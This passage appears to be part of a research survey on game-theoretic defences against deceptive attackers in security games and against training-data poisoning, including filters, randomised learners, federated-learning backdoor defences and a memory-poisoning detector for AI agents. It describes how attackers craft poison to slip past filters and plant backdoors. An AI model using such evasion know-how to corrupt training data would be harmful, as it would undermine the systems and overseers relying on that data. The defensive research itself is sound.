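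*Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2020) studies a deceiver of this kind against a defender who fits a quantal response model. All the attackers have the same payoffs, which the defender knows. The honest attackers choose targets by the quantal response formula with a fixed λ, while the deceiver is perfectly rational. Rangers usually can't tell whose snare they have found, so the defender fits a single λ to the pooled record and plays the best response to it. The deceiver then attacks whichever target is best for him.

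The person falsifying the record can add attacks to it but can't alter anyone else's. Under each coverage, the number he adds is at most f times the number of honest attacks, so his share of the record is at most f/(1 + f).

The maximum-likelihood λ is the one for which the model's average attacker utility equals the average in the record. False attacks on poor targets therefore lower λ, and false attacks on good ones raise it. If the record holds N attacks under one coverage, an extra attack on target i changes λ by approximately

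(U_i − Ū) / (N · V)

where Ū and V are the mean and variance of the attacker's utility under the fitted model. In the two-target game with equal coverage and λ = 1, Ū is 1.23 and V is 0.197. With 100 attacks on record, one more hit on B lowers λ by about 0.037, while one more hit on A raises it by only 0.014. It is therefore easier for the deceiver to make the group look careless than to make it look careful.

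In larger games, the attacker has to work out how his attacks change λ, how λ changes the defender's coverage, and how her coverage changes his payoff. GAMBO, an algorithm by Nguyen and colleagues, calculates these three effects, multiplies them, and repeatedly adjusts the attacks to raise his payoff. The slope of his payoff is undefined wherever his best target changes, so the algorithm treats him as a quantal attacker with a very large λ. It also treats the number of attacks on each target as continuous and may stop at a local optimum, so the damage it finds is not necessarily the worst possible.

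In the main experiments, the defender had 40 targets and trained on five random coverages, with 50 honest attacks under each. Each data point averages more than 3,000 generated games. When the rational attacker behaved honestly, the fitted λ rose with his share of the record. When he lied, he could lower it to a very small value. Lying gave him a significantly higher payoff and the defender a significantly lower one, and both effects grew quickly as his share increased from 10% to 90%. He did best when the honest attackers chose almost at random.

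A low λ helps the attacker because the model then predicts attacks on almost every target. The defender moves guards to targets that a careful attacker would ignore, which leaves fewer guards on the targets the attacker wants.

The same lie does little damage in the two-target game. Suppose the honest attackers have λ = 10 and the deceiver makes a fifth of the recorded attacks, all on B, while the defender covers both targets equally. The fitted λ falls to about 1.4, and she reduces coverage of A from 0.68 to 0.63. She then loses 0.37 to each attack, up from 0.34 for honest attacks and 0.32 for the deceiver's. If she rules out negative values of λ, the quantal model always keeps her coverage of A between 0.625 and 0.75, whereas the habit model can send the guard to the wrong target. In games with 40 targets, a change in λ can move many more guards.

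### Working back to the honest λ

Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021), in *Countering attacker data manipulation in security games*, show how the defender can estimate the honest attackers' λ from a manipulated record. They start with what the deceiver can make her learn. Let U(λ) be a quantal attacker's expected utility, averaged over the coverages in the record. It rises with λ, because more reliable attackers earn more. The deceiver induces the highest possible λ by always hitting the best target, and the lowest by always hitting the worst:

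U(λ_high) = (1 − ε)U(λ_true) + ε · U_best

U(λ_low) = (1 − ε)U(λ_true) + ε · U_worst

Here U_best and U_worst are the average utilities of the best and worst targets under those coverages. He can make her learn any value between λ_low and λ_high, but only those values. This treats attacks as divisible and assumes that honest attacks match their probabilities exactly. In the two-target game with equal coverage, an honest λ of 1 and a deceptive share of 0.2, the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.29.

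The deceiver picks the value in the interval that he would most like the defender to learn. His preference depends only on how she will respond to each value, not on the honest attackers. Both ends of the interval rise with the true λ, so if the honest attackers were more rational, his choice would either rise or stay the same. The true values that could have produced a given learned λ therefore form a single unbroken range.

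In the two-target game, the deceiver wants the defender to learn the lowest λ possible. If she knows that he makes 20% of the attacks and she learns λ = 0.34, she can infer that the true value is 1. A larger share of the attacks lets him hide more. At 37.5%, he can make the split between A and B almost even for any true λ between 0 and about 1.39. The defender then learns a λ near zero and can infer only that the true value lies in that range.

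For larger games, Butler and colleagues find each end of the range by binary search. To test a candidate value, the defender solves the deceiver's problem as if that value were true and finds the λ he would make her learn. In the search for the upper end, the candidate is too high if this λ is higher than the one she actually learned. Otherwise, she tries a higher candidate. The search for the lower end is similar.

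### Allowing for small samples

With only 50 honest attacks under each coverage, chance can move the attack frequencies far from those the quantal formula predicts. Butler and colleagues therefore separate the effect of chance from that of λ. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per target, ordered from the worst target for the attacker to the best. Each segment's length equals the probability of an attack on its target, so a random number between 0 and 1 picks each target with the right probability.

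In the two-target game with equal coverage, B's segment ends at 0.27 when λ = 1 and at 0.12 when λ = 2, so the random number 0.2 gives an attack on B in the first case and on A in the second. Raising λ never moves a given number to a worse target. So for any fixed set of random numbers, a higher true λ still can't lead to a lower learned λ, and the binary search works as before.

The defender doesn't know which random numbers produced the actual record, so in the experiments she runs the search with ten different sets and takes the smallest range that contains all the results. Butler and colleagues don't prove how likely this range is to include the true λ. They also discarded outlying samples of honest attacks to stop them from disrupting the search. A defender can do this with samples she simulates, but she has only one real record.

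### Planning for the whole range

The defender then chooses the coverage c that maximises

f · D_j(c) + min over λ in the range of Σ_i q_i(c; λ) D_i(c)

where D_i(c) is her expected payoff from an attack on target i, and j is the deceiver's best target. The first term covers the deceiver, who has stopped pretending and attacks rationally. The second covers honest attackers with whichever λ in the range is worst for her. She solves the problem once for each possible j and keeps the best solution.

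This is a maximin calculation over λ alone, so unlike the maximin strategy for the whole game, it doesn't protect her against an attacker who has different payoffs or ignores the quantal formula. It also optimistically assumes, as strong Stackelberg planning does, that when several targets are equally good for the deceiver, he attacks the one she would choose.

In the two-target game with an honest λ of 1 and a deceptive share of 0.2, a defender who ignores the deception covers A with probability 0.625. The new plan raises this to about 0.69 and lowers her average loss from 0.451 to 0.444. She would lose 0.5 with maximin, so in this example she does better by learning even if she ignores the deception.

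Butler and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated games with 20 and 30 targets. The defender again had five training coverages with 50 honest attacks under each, and each data point averages more than 200 games. When the defender ignored deception, her payoff fell more and more steeply as the share of deceptive attacks rose, which they describe as exponential. With the new method, it fell much more gradually. The improvement was statistically significant and similar in size for 20 and 30 targets.

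When the defender used the new method, the deceiver's payoff fell as his share of the attacks rose. She knows his share, so the larger it is, the more weight her plan gives to stopping a rational attacker. He might therefore do better by making fewer attacks, but the model doesn't include that option.

The recovered range of λ grew wider with the deceptive share and with the true λ. Even when the range was wide, planning for its worst value worked much better than trusting the learned λ. Some of the gain may have come from planning for a known share of rational attackers, which the defender could do without recovering λ, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. They also don't include a defender who plays a Stackelberg or maximin strategy, so they don't show whether a learner who allows for deception beats an equilibrium defence.

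The binary search is also slow because every step requires solving the deceiver's whole problem. Once the range was known, planning coverage for 500 targets took less than ten minutes, but the search for the range reached its 100-minute limit with far fewer targets.

### What the defender must already know

The method requires the defender to know the attackers' payoffs, which must be the same for all of them. If the deceiver's payoffs differ from the others', the defender will miscalculate how it would lie and infer the wrong λ. All the honest attackers must also share one λ, although real poachers vary.

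The defender must also know the deceptive share. Suppose 58.5% of the attacks in the two-target record are on A. The table shows the honest λ she would infer for different deceptive shares if she assumes that every false attack is on B.

| Assumed deceptive share | Honest attacks on A | Inferred λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 65.0% | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 83.5% | 1.63 |

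The record fits all four rows equally well. Trying several coverages helps less than it does with honest attackers, because the deceiver can choose a different set of false attacks under each one. Kinsey (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making*, gives the example of a security force that has intelligence about a group of attackers and its capabilities. A defender without such intelligence might estimate the falsified share of the record by comparing it with older data, but Kinsey leaves this, and any guarantee for the resulting defence, to future work. Snares that rangers miss would add another error.

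The method also assumes that the defender learns once and then keeps her new coverage, so the deceiver can stop lying once the learning phase ends. If she kept updating her model, he would have to weigh the profit from each attack against what it would reveal to her.

Finally, she has to predict how deeply the deceiver reasons. Butler and colleagues use a *cognitive hierarchy*, in which each player assumes the others reason no more deeply than some fixed level. At level 1, the rational attacker behaves honestly and the defender trusts the record. A level-2 attacker lies to a level-1 defender. The method is designed for a level-2 defender, who expects attackers of level 2 or below. A level-3 attacker would expect her correction and choose his lie accordingly.

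Butler and colleagues chose this approach because a full equilibrium is very hard to compute when the defender has no prior probabilities for the honest λ. They also cite evidence that people in experimental games mostly reason at low levels, but this is weaker support here because their deceiver is perfectly rational and solves a difficult optimisation problem. In the two-target game, a level-3 attacker would gain nothing by changing his lie, since a lower λ in the record always gives a lower estimate after correction. In larger games, he may want the defender to estimate an intermediate λ and could choose a different lie to allow for the correction, but their experiments don't test such an attacker.

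### Lying repeatedly to an unfamiliar learner

*Behavioral Learning in Security Games* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2023), the published version of *The Art of Manipulation*, studies a defender who refits her model after every round. One rational attacker makes all the attacks, up to 50 a round, for four or eight rounds. He plans all his attacks in advance, assuming she will fit a particular model.

Nguyen and Sinha tested attackers who assumed, correctly or incorrectly, that the defender used quantal response, SUQR or SHARP. They generated 60 games for each number of targets, with payoffs between −10 and 10. In four-round games with 12 targets, an attacker who assumed quantal response earned an average of 1.03 when he was right, 0.41 when the defender used SUQR and 0.20 when she used SHARP. When both sides played their strong Stackelberg strategies, he earned 0.03.

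Keeping the model secret therefore reduces the attacker's gain but doesn't usually eliminate it. In one exception, in the 12-target games, an attacker who planned for SHARP, the most complex of the three models, but faced a defender using quantal response did worse than if he had been honest. An attacker who doesn't know the model is probably better off assuming a simple one.

Kinsey found similar results outside security games, using false data designed to spoil decisions such as how to invest in shares. Data designed to mislead a model trained for accuracy often also harmed a model trained directly for good decisions, which is the approach Perrault and colleagues use. Training for the defender's result therefore does not by itself protect against false data. Attacks designed for models trained this way took much more computation and were unreliable on synthetic data, though they worked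 better on average in the investment problem. These tests used only five random seeds.

In Nguyen and Sinha's experiments, the defender did significantly worse by learning from the manipulated record than she would have done by playing the Stackelberg equilibrium, whether or not the attacker had guessed her model. But the comparison favours the equilibrium defence, because she already knew the payoffs and the only attacker was perfectly rational, and so made no genuine mistakes for her to exploit.

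The attacker gained less per round on average over eight rounds than over four, because a false attack late in the game has less effect on the long record and leaves the attacker fewer rounds in which to benefit from it. Nguyen and Sinha leave the design of a defence to future work.

Kinsey describes an earlier study by Nguyen, Butler and Xu that does compute an equilibrium for a repeated game with deception. The computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so they also tried limiting how far the players remember and look ahead. The defender still did significantly better than one who ignored the deception.

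### When the defender may learn the wrong lie

An attacker who knows which model the defender uses still can't be sure what λ she will learn, since she may see only some of his attacks. *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response* (Nguyen and Yadav, 2022) assumes that he attacks as if he had some chosen value of λ, and that she learns a value within δ of it. He chooses the λ that gives him the best worst-case result. Unlike the deceiver in Butler's model, he makes all the attacks himself and keeps up the act after she changes her defence.

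In the simulations, deception raised the attacker's payoff by 61% over honest play in one comparison, and uncertainty about what the defender would learn reduced his payoff by only 4%. His payoff fell steadily as δ increased. He had no reason to lie in zero-sum games. Against any fixed coverage, a quantal attacker earns more as λ rises, so the lowest payoff the defender can hold him to also rises. In a zero-sum game, her best response holds him to that payoff, so he wants her to treat him as fully rational.

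The two-target game is not zero-sum, and the attacker does benefit from lying in it. With no uncertainty, the attacker does best by acting as though λ were about 3.5. The defender then covers A with probability 0.65. The attacker gains about 0.98 per attack instead of 0.75 in the Stackelberg equilibrium, and the defender loses 0.41 instead of 0.25.

As a remedy, Nguyen and Yadav have the defender commit in advance to a coverage for every λ she might learn. They prove that she needs at most two coverages, one for when the learned λ is below a certain threshold and another, worse for the attacker, for when it is above. To avoid the second coverage, the attacker attacks as if he had the λ that suits her best. In their three-target example, he does best by attacking completely at random.

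If the attacker can imitate any λ, this policy gives the defender at least her strong Stackelberg payoff, and in the two-target game it gives her no more than that. Her best policy in that game is the fixed equilibrium defence, which covers A with probability just under 3/4 whatever λ she learns.

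## Poisoned training sets with an equilibrium filter

A defender who suspects data poisoning can choose which examples to remove from her training set. An equilibrium filter removes examples by a rule that assumes the attacker knows the rule. A defence that learns the attacker's behaviour is worth using only if it performs better than this fixed filter.

### Filtering by distance

A classifier treats each example as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Examples of one class usually gather around a centre, which is their average. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe a filter that keeps an example x with label y only if

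‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

where μ_y is the centre of class y and r_y is the filter's radius. Poison far from the centre generally does more harm, because a few extreme examples can move the boundary between classes a long way. A loose filter lets these examples through. A strict one stops them, but it also discards genuine examples that happen to be unusual.

Steinhardt and colleagues combined this filter with one that measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, then computed strong attacks against the pair. When the classifier had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, its error stayed at or below 4% even when the attacker added false examples equal to 30% of the clean data. On film reviews, adding just 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have nearly 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant, which makes it much easier for the attacker to create harmful examples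 that pass the filter.

These results assume that the defender knows the true centres. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the centres from the poisoned data instead, the attacker could shift them towards his examples. With 30% poison, the error on the digits rose to 40%. With 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the attack would do little damage.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) derives a bound on this dragging for a filter that keeps updating its centre. An attacker who supplies a share ν of the incoming data can shift the centre by at most ν/(1 − ν) of the radius on average, however long he continues. That is about a twentieth of the radius when ν is 5% and a quarter when it is 20%. The defender can also fix the centres using a small clean data set collected before the attacker had access, as *An Investigation of Data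 Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes.

### Two filters

Suppose the attacker can place his poison far from the centre or near it. Far poison that gets through the filter lowers the defender's accuracy by 12 points, and near poison lowers it by 3. Her strict filter stops all the far poison and none of the near, but it also removes genuine data, which lowers accuracy by 4 points. Her loose filter stops neither kind and doesn't lower accuracy itself. The table gives her total loss of accuracy in points.

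| Filter | Far poison | Near poison |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 12 | 3 |
| Strict | 4 | 7 |

If she uses the strict filter with probability s, she loses 12 − 8s on average against far poison and 3 + 4s against near poison. Both equal 6 at s = 0.75. The game is zero-sum, so this mix is also her maximin strategy. Using the strict filter every time would risk a loss of 7, and using the loose one every time would risk 12.

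Learning therefore helps only if it brings her loss below 6. She can use the strict filter and lose 4 if she knows all the poison is far, or use the loose one and lose 3 if she knows it is all near. If she guesses wrong, she loses 7 or 12.

More generally, if a share q of the poison is far and harm is proportional to the number of false examples, the defender loses 7 − 3q with the strict filter and 3 + 9q with the loose one. The strict filter is the best response when q exceeds 1/3. She loses 5.2 with the strict filter at q = 0.6, and 3.9 with the loose filter at q = 0.1. With the equilibrium mix she loses 6 at every q, so the attacker's mistakes do not help her unless she learns about them.

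If she acts on a belief and always uses the strict filter, she could gain 2 points over the equilibrium mix or lose 1. If she always uses the loose filter, she could gain 3 or lose 6. She should therefore want much stronger evidence before loosening the filter than before tightening it.

The equilibrium loss of 6 is an average over random draws. A defender who trains her model only once has a one-in-four chance of drawing the loose filter, and then loses 12 if the poison is far. She must also keep the draw secret until the attacker has inserted the poison. If he sees it first, he uses near poison against the strict filter and far poison against the loose one, which raises her average loss to 8.25. In that case she would do better to use the strict filter every time.

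### Why a single filter may be unstable

Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse a version of this game with a continuous range of distances. The attacker places n_i false examples at each distance r_i he chooses, and the defender picks a radius θ. He tries to maximise, and she to minimise,

U = Σ E(r_i, n_i) + Γ(θ)

where the sum covers only the examples that survive the filter, those with r_i ≤ θ. E is the harm they do, which grows with distance. Γ is the cost of losing genuine data, which grows as the filter tightens. The attacker acts first, but the defender cannot tell which examples are his, so Ou and Samavi treat the two choices as simultaneous.

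If the defender always uses the same radius, the attacker puts all his poison just inside it. She can then remove all of it by tightening the filter slightly, so he moves it further in. This continues until the poison does so little harm that stopping it is not worth the loss of genuine data. She then opens the filter wide, he moves his poison back out, and the cycle repeats.

According to the abstract, the paper proves that no pure equilibrium (one in which neither player randomises) exists, but the formal proposition is only that one is "very unlikely". Ou (2020) states the exception more precisely in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, a master's thesis that extends the work. A pure equilibrium can exist only if the distance at which poison stops being harmful equals the distance at which tightening the filter further stops being worthwhile.

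The attacker can bring this coincidence about, because the second distance depends on where he has put his poison. Suppose near poison did no harm in the two-filter game. The defender would then lose 4 with the strict filter wherever the poison was. As long as at least a third of it was far, she would lose 4 or more if she switched to the loose filter, so she could use the strict filter every time in equilibrium. A continuous range of radii makes this harder to arrange, because she can loosen the filter by a tiny amount and admit only poison that does almost no harm. Ou's own algorithm still returned a single filter in four of the cases it was used on.

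Ou and Samavi also prove that a mixed equilibrium exists, using a theorem on games with discontinuous payoffs and treating Γ as a continuous curve. The details of this proof matter little, because Nash's theorem already guarantees an equilibrium if the players choose from a finite list of filters and distances.

A more serious problem is that the payoff adds E and Γ, which assumes that discarding genuine data does not change the harm done by the remaining poison. But the thesis reports that a very strict filter made the attack on one data set more harmful, because it removed so many genuine examples that the remaining poison became a much larger share of the training data.

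### Choosing the probabilities

In equilibrium, the attacker must do equally well by placing poison just inside any of the radii the defender uses. The product

P(θ ≥ r) · E(r)

therefore has the same value at every radius r in her mix. It is the probability that poison at that distance survives, multiplied by the harm it does. In the two-filter game, far poison survives a quarter of the time and does 12 points of harm, while near poison always survives and does 3, so both products are 3. Adding the average cost of lost genuine data, which is also 3, gives the total loss of 6.

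Ou and Samavi prove the condition by contradiction. If poison at one radius were worth less to the attacker than poison at another, he would put none at the first radius. The defender could then loosen the filter at that radius and keep more genuine data without helping the attacker.

The condition also determines the probabilities. Poison inside the smallest radius in the mix, r_min, always survives, so the chance that poison at r survives must be E(r_min)/E(r). To find good radii, the defender first estimates E and Γ by attacking her own model with various filters in place. The algorithm starts with a few radii, works out their probabilities and then adjusts the radii step by step to reduce

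N · E(r_min) + Σ p_i Γ(r_i)

where N is the expected number of false examples and p_i is the probability of using radius r_i. It should stop when further steps make almost no difference. The published pseudocode has the stopping rule the wrong way round and would continue after that point, which is presumably a misprint.

### Tests with a fifth of the data poisoned

Ou and Samavi tested the algorithm on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, using a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. They assumed the attacker knew the defence, controlled 20% of the training data and placed the poisoned data optimally. A mix of two filters, which removed 5.8% and 15.7% of the data, achieved 85.6% accuracy. A mix of three achieved 86.1%, and using up to five made little further difference. The thesis reports 84.8% for the best single filter, which removed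 20% of the data.

The two mixes cannot both be equilibria of the game as defined. By the indifference condition, the first implies that poison just inside the 15.7% filter does 51% as much harm as poison just inside the 5.8% filter. Under the second, the corresponding figures are 50% for a 9.4% filter and 33% for a 16.3% filter. Harm would therefore have to rise slightly as the filter tightened from 9.4% to 15.7%, but the model assumes that it always falls.

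Ou ran further tests in which the defender started with a clean data set and the attacker poisoned later additions. These tests also used MNIST images of handwritten 1s and 7s. The score was accuracy minus 0.2 points for every 1% of genuine data removed. Besides the distance filter, Ou tested one based on principal component analysis, which is stricter in directions where genuine examples vary little. The table gives the published scores, then scores recalculated from the published accuracy and removal figures.

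| Data and filter | Mix | Best single filter | Mix, recalculated | Single, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, distance, no clean set | 86.1 | 84.8 | n/a | n/a |
| Spambase, principal components, no clean set | 88.8 | 88.3 | n/a | n/a |
| Spambase, distance | 82.6 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 81.8 |
| MNIST, distance | 91.8 | 91.5 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| Spambase, principal components | 86.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.1 |
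| MNIST, principal components | 96.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.5 |

The mix has the higher published score in every row, but the recalculation reverses two of the results. The error could be in the scores or in the figures used to calculate them. For the distance filter on MNIST, for example, the thesis reports that the mix removed 10.6% of genuine data, but the listed filters and probabilities suggest about 5%, which would give the published score of 91.8.

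The margins are also small. The Spambase test set has 1,381 emails, so the largest gain of 1.3 points is about 18 emails, and a gain of 0.1 points is about one. Ou appears to have tried single filters only in steps of 10%, while the algorithm could use any percentage in a mix. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a finer choice of radius rather than from randomising.

The choice of distance measure mattered more. When the defender had a clean set, switching from the distance filter to principal components raised the published scores by 3.7 points on Spambase and 4.2 on MNIST. Another filter removed examples that were hard to fit with a model trained on the clean set. At a suitable threshold, it made the attack's effect insignificant but discarded 9% of genuine emails and 0.6% of genuine digits. The algorithm's solution was to use that one threshold every time.

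None of these tests measures the value of learning about an attacker, because the attacker always places his poison optimally and so has no habits to exploit. In terms of the two-filter game, the experiments compare a loss of 6 with a loss of 7, but never with the loss of 4 or 3 that a defender could achieve against a predictable attacker. The defender does use data to estimate E and Γ, but the data come from attacks on her own model, so she learns how much harm poison could do at each distance but not where this attacker will put it.

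Ou also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's goal, which is to reduce the accuracy she is trying to protect, and leaves other objectives to future work. An attacker might instead want the model to misclassify only images that carry a hidden mark, and a filter tuned to protect overall accuracy could miss his attack entirely.

### When a learner has to randomise

Against some attacks, randomising gains far more than a point or two of accuracy. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows which example the model will have to classify and alters a share η of the training data to make the model misclassify it.

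In their simplest case, a learner must predict the next toss of a fair coin from past tosses. Suppose there are 10,000 past tosses, and an attacker who knows the next result can alter 200 of them. The number of heads will nearly always be within 200 of 5,000, so the attacker can almost always make the wrong side the majority. A learner who predicts whichever side has come up more often is then wrong nearly every time, instead of half the time.

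She can do much better by drawing a random cut-off between 36% and 64% and predicting heads only if the recorded share of heads exceeds it. The attacker can move that share by two percentage points, so he controls her prediction only if the cut-off falls within two points of 50%. This happens one time in seven, and her error rate is about 57%. The error rate stays the same even if he sees the cut-off before altering the data, whereas randomly choosing between two filters works only if the choice is secret.

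Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a randomised learner can keep the extra error to roughly √(dη), where d measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and that no learner can do substantially better in the worst case. Earlier work had shown that a small amount of poison can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 100% when the family isn't guaranteed to contain a classifier that fits the data perfectly. The randomised learner picks each classifier with a probability that falls exponentially with its training error. This is the quantal response formula again, except that the defender sometimes picks classifiers with higher training error deliberately rather than by mistake.

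### Newer equilibrium models

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) presents FLORAL, a method that trains a model against a simulated attacker instead of filtering out poisoned examples. FLORAL treats the model as a Stackelberg leader and the attacker as a follower who changes labels. In each round, the attacker finds the examples that most influence the boundary between classes and flips the labels of a random half of them. The model then takes one training step on the altered data. Bal and colleagues prove that this process converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one.

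On a simple artificial data set with a quarter of the labels flipped, FLORAL finished with 76.8% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for the best alternative. On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, it reached 86.4%, compared with 85.9% for the best alternative and 77.2% for an ordinary fine-tuned language model. It lost almost no accuracy on clean data.

The false labels already in these data sets came from fixed procedures, not from an attacker responding to FLORAL. A defender who had recognised the procedure could have trained against it. Bal and colleagues gave several of the competing methods the true share of false labels, but gave none of them a model of how the attacker chose those labels.

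An equilibrium with a single fixed threshold may exist if the defender commits to the threshold first. *MEMSAD* (2026) argues that one does exist for a detector that screens entries in an AI agent's memory, when the defender can choose only the threshold. This is consistent with the chase described by Ou and Samavi, because a committed defender cannot change her threshold after the attacker responds. A fixed threshold can still lose more than a random one. In the two-filter game, the best fixed commitment is the strict filter, which loses 7, while choosing randomly between the filters loses 6.

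Several recent models concern *federated learning*, in which many devices train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server or to each other. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, give suspicious updates less weight instead of accepting or rejecting them. Payoffs then change smoothly instead of jumping at a filter's cutoff, and the game has an approximate equilibrium in which the server does not have to randomise.

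In tests on traffic signs, attackers tried to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that makes the model misread a sign. They succeeded 1.1–11% of the time, compared with 23–76% against two other defences. The weights also depend on each device's reputation from earlier rounds, so the defence is partly learned. The results don't separate the benefit of the reputation scores from that of the equilibrium calculation.

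*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) uses a lightweight check on updates and a system of rewards to make poisoning unprofitable. The scheme kept accuracy high on two image data sets when half the participants were malicious. Such a scheme can deter only attackers who care about the reward.

### A defence that costs money

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies vehicles that jointly train a model to recognise false safety messages. The attacker gives genuine messages in the training data the extreme values typical of false ones, but keeps their "genuine" labels. The model then learns to accept false messages with those values. The defence looks for examples whose features do not fit their labels, then relabels or removes them.

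Their game asks only whether to attack and whether to defend. Let r_A be the attack's success rate without the defence, r_D its success rate with it, and Δ the difference. Attacking costs c_A and defending costs c_D. If attacking pays only when there is no defence, and the defence costs less than Δ, both players randomise in equilibrium:

probability of attack = c_D / Δ

probability of defence = (r_A − c_A) / Δ

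Suppose the attack succeeds 80% of the time without the defence and 20% with it, and that c_A is 0.5 and c_D is 0.15. The attacker then attacks a quarter of the time and the defender defends half the time. The table gives the defender's average loss, including the cost of defending, at this and other attack rates.

| Attack rate | Always defend | Never defend | Defend half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
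| 5% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| 100% | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.575 |

A defender's best response is to always defend if the attack rate is above its equilibrium value, c_D/Δ, and never defend if it is below. At an attack rate of 5%, learning the rate cuts her loss from 0.10 to 0.04.

This game is not zero-sum, so the defender's equilibrium strategy has no maximin guarantee. It loses 0.575 to an attacker who attacks every time, while always defending never loses more than 0.35. Sagduyu and colleagues assume that both sides know all the costs and success rates, and the equilibrium is very sensitive to errors in these values. If attacking costs 0.3 instead of the assumed 0.5, an attacker who faces a defence half the time expects to profit from every attempt and will always attack.

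### The proposal to learn from the poisoner

Farchi, Shehory and Barash (2019), in *Defending via strategic ML selection*, describe a defender who can choose which interchangeable features of the data to train on. In one example, she uses one feature from each of two pairs, and the attacker corrupts one feature from each pair. If both choose at random, he corrupts on average one of the two features she uses, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a test on pictures of clothing, with no attack, a classifier given 250–300 randomly chosen pixels was about as accurate as one given all 784, which supports the assumption that many features are interchangeable.

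Farchi and colleagues note that a real attacker may not play his equilibrium strategy, and suggest that the defender learn what he does and best-respond to it. For example, if he corrupts the first feature of each pair 80% of the time, she could always use the second and reduce the average number of corrupted features she uses from 1 to 0.4. They leave this to future work. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024) studies a related problem, in which the filter changes between rounds as the attacker tries to evade it.

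## Poisoned training sets with a defender that adapts

A company that retrains a model every week gives an attacker a new chance to poison the training data each time, and also gets new evidence of what he is doing. An equilibrium filter ignores this evidence because its rule stays the same whatever data arrives. A defender who adapts to the poison could do better if the attacker behaves predictably, but she needs some way to detect the poison and enough time to respond.

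### Trimming that reacts to the last round

In *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, a collector gathers a batch of data each round and discards everything above a chosen percentile. The attacker knows the previous round's cut-off. The collector scores each batch with a quality measure that both sides know, then chooses the next cut-off.

The paper proposes two rules, the first called Tit-for-tat. If the reference cut-off is the 90th percentile, the defender starts leniently at the 91st. Once a batch scores too low, she moves to the 87th permanently, whereas true tit-for-tat would forgive an attacker who went back to behaving well. The rule works poorly when quality varies by chance, for example because people add random noise to their answers to protect their privacy. An unlucky batch will eventually score too low and end the lenient phase.

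The second rule, Elastic, replaces this permanent punishment with a small adjustment. If the attacker put his poison at percentile A in the last round, her next cut-off is

90 + k(A − 91)

where k is 0.1 or 0.5. With k = 0.5, poison at the 87th percentile brings the cut-off down to the 88th. The rule assumes that she can find out where last round's poison was, although a collector who knows that could usually delete it as well.

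Neither rule estimates anything about the attacker beyond his latest behaviour, and he can exploit this. Under the Elastic rule, poison far from the centre loosens the next cut-off. With k = 0.5, he could put one batch of poison at the 99th percentile, where the defender discards it, and the next just under the 94th, where the loosened cut-off lets it through. The paper does not test this simplest form of feigned behaviour.

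### Why leniency can pay

The argument for starting leniently comes from a small game. Suppose heavy poison does 10 units of harm and light poison does 2. Strict trimming removes all the poison but does 6 units of harm by discarding genuine data. Lenient trimming removes none of the poison and does 1 unit of harm in the same way. The table gives the collector's loss, then the attacker's gain.

| Trimming | Light poison | Heavy poison |
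|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3 / 2 | 11 / 10 |
| Strict | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 |

These numbers follow the paper's ranking of the costs. In the paper's payoff table, the signs for lenient trimming and heavy poison appear to be reversed, which gives the attacker a loss when the attack succeeds.

The paper introduces the game as zero-sum, but the collector also loses genuine data, and the attacker gains nothing from that loss. Unlike players in a zero-sum game, the two sides have a reason to cooperate, because both do better with light poison and lenient trimming than with strict trimming.

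The paper also likens the game to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has one action that is best whatever the other does. The attacker nearly fits this description, since heavy poison is never worse for him than light. The collector has no such action. She should trim strictly against heavy poison and leniently against light, so she benefits from knowing what he will do. In a single round, every equilibrium has her trimming strictly and losing 6, which is also her maximin result. If she can get him to hold back over many rounds, she loses only 3 per round, but she risks losing 11 whenever he breaks the arrangement.

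Whether he holds back depends on how much he values the future and how often she misses a breach. Let d be the value he puts on a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now, and let p be the probability that a breach goes unnoticed. Under Tit-for-tat, he cooperates if this costs him less than a fraction

d(1 − p) / (1 − dp)

of what he could gain in a round. With d = 0.9, the fraction is 0.82 if she misses half of all breaches and 0.47 if she misses nine in ten. If she misses them all, he has no reason to cooperate.

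### Tests of the trimming rules

The experiments compared both adaptive rules against no trimming and against fixed cut-offs. In clustering tests on three data sets, no trimming worked best when poison made up at most 1% of the data. At 20–50% poison, the adaptive rules generally did best, especially Elastic with k = 0.5. In a classification test with 600 records, accuracy on clean data was 96.8%. At an attack ratio of 0.4, Tit-for-tat reached 96.1% and the two Elastic versions 95.6% and 95.7%, compared with 95.5% for no trimming and 95.1% and 94.9% for the fixed cut-offs.

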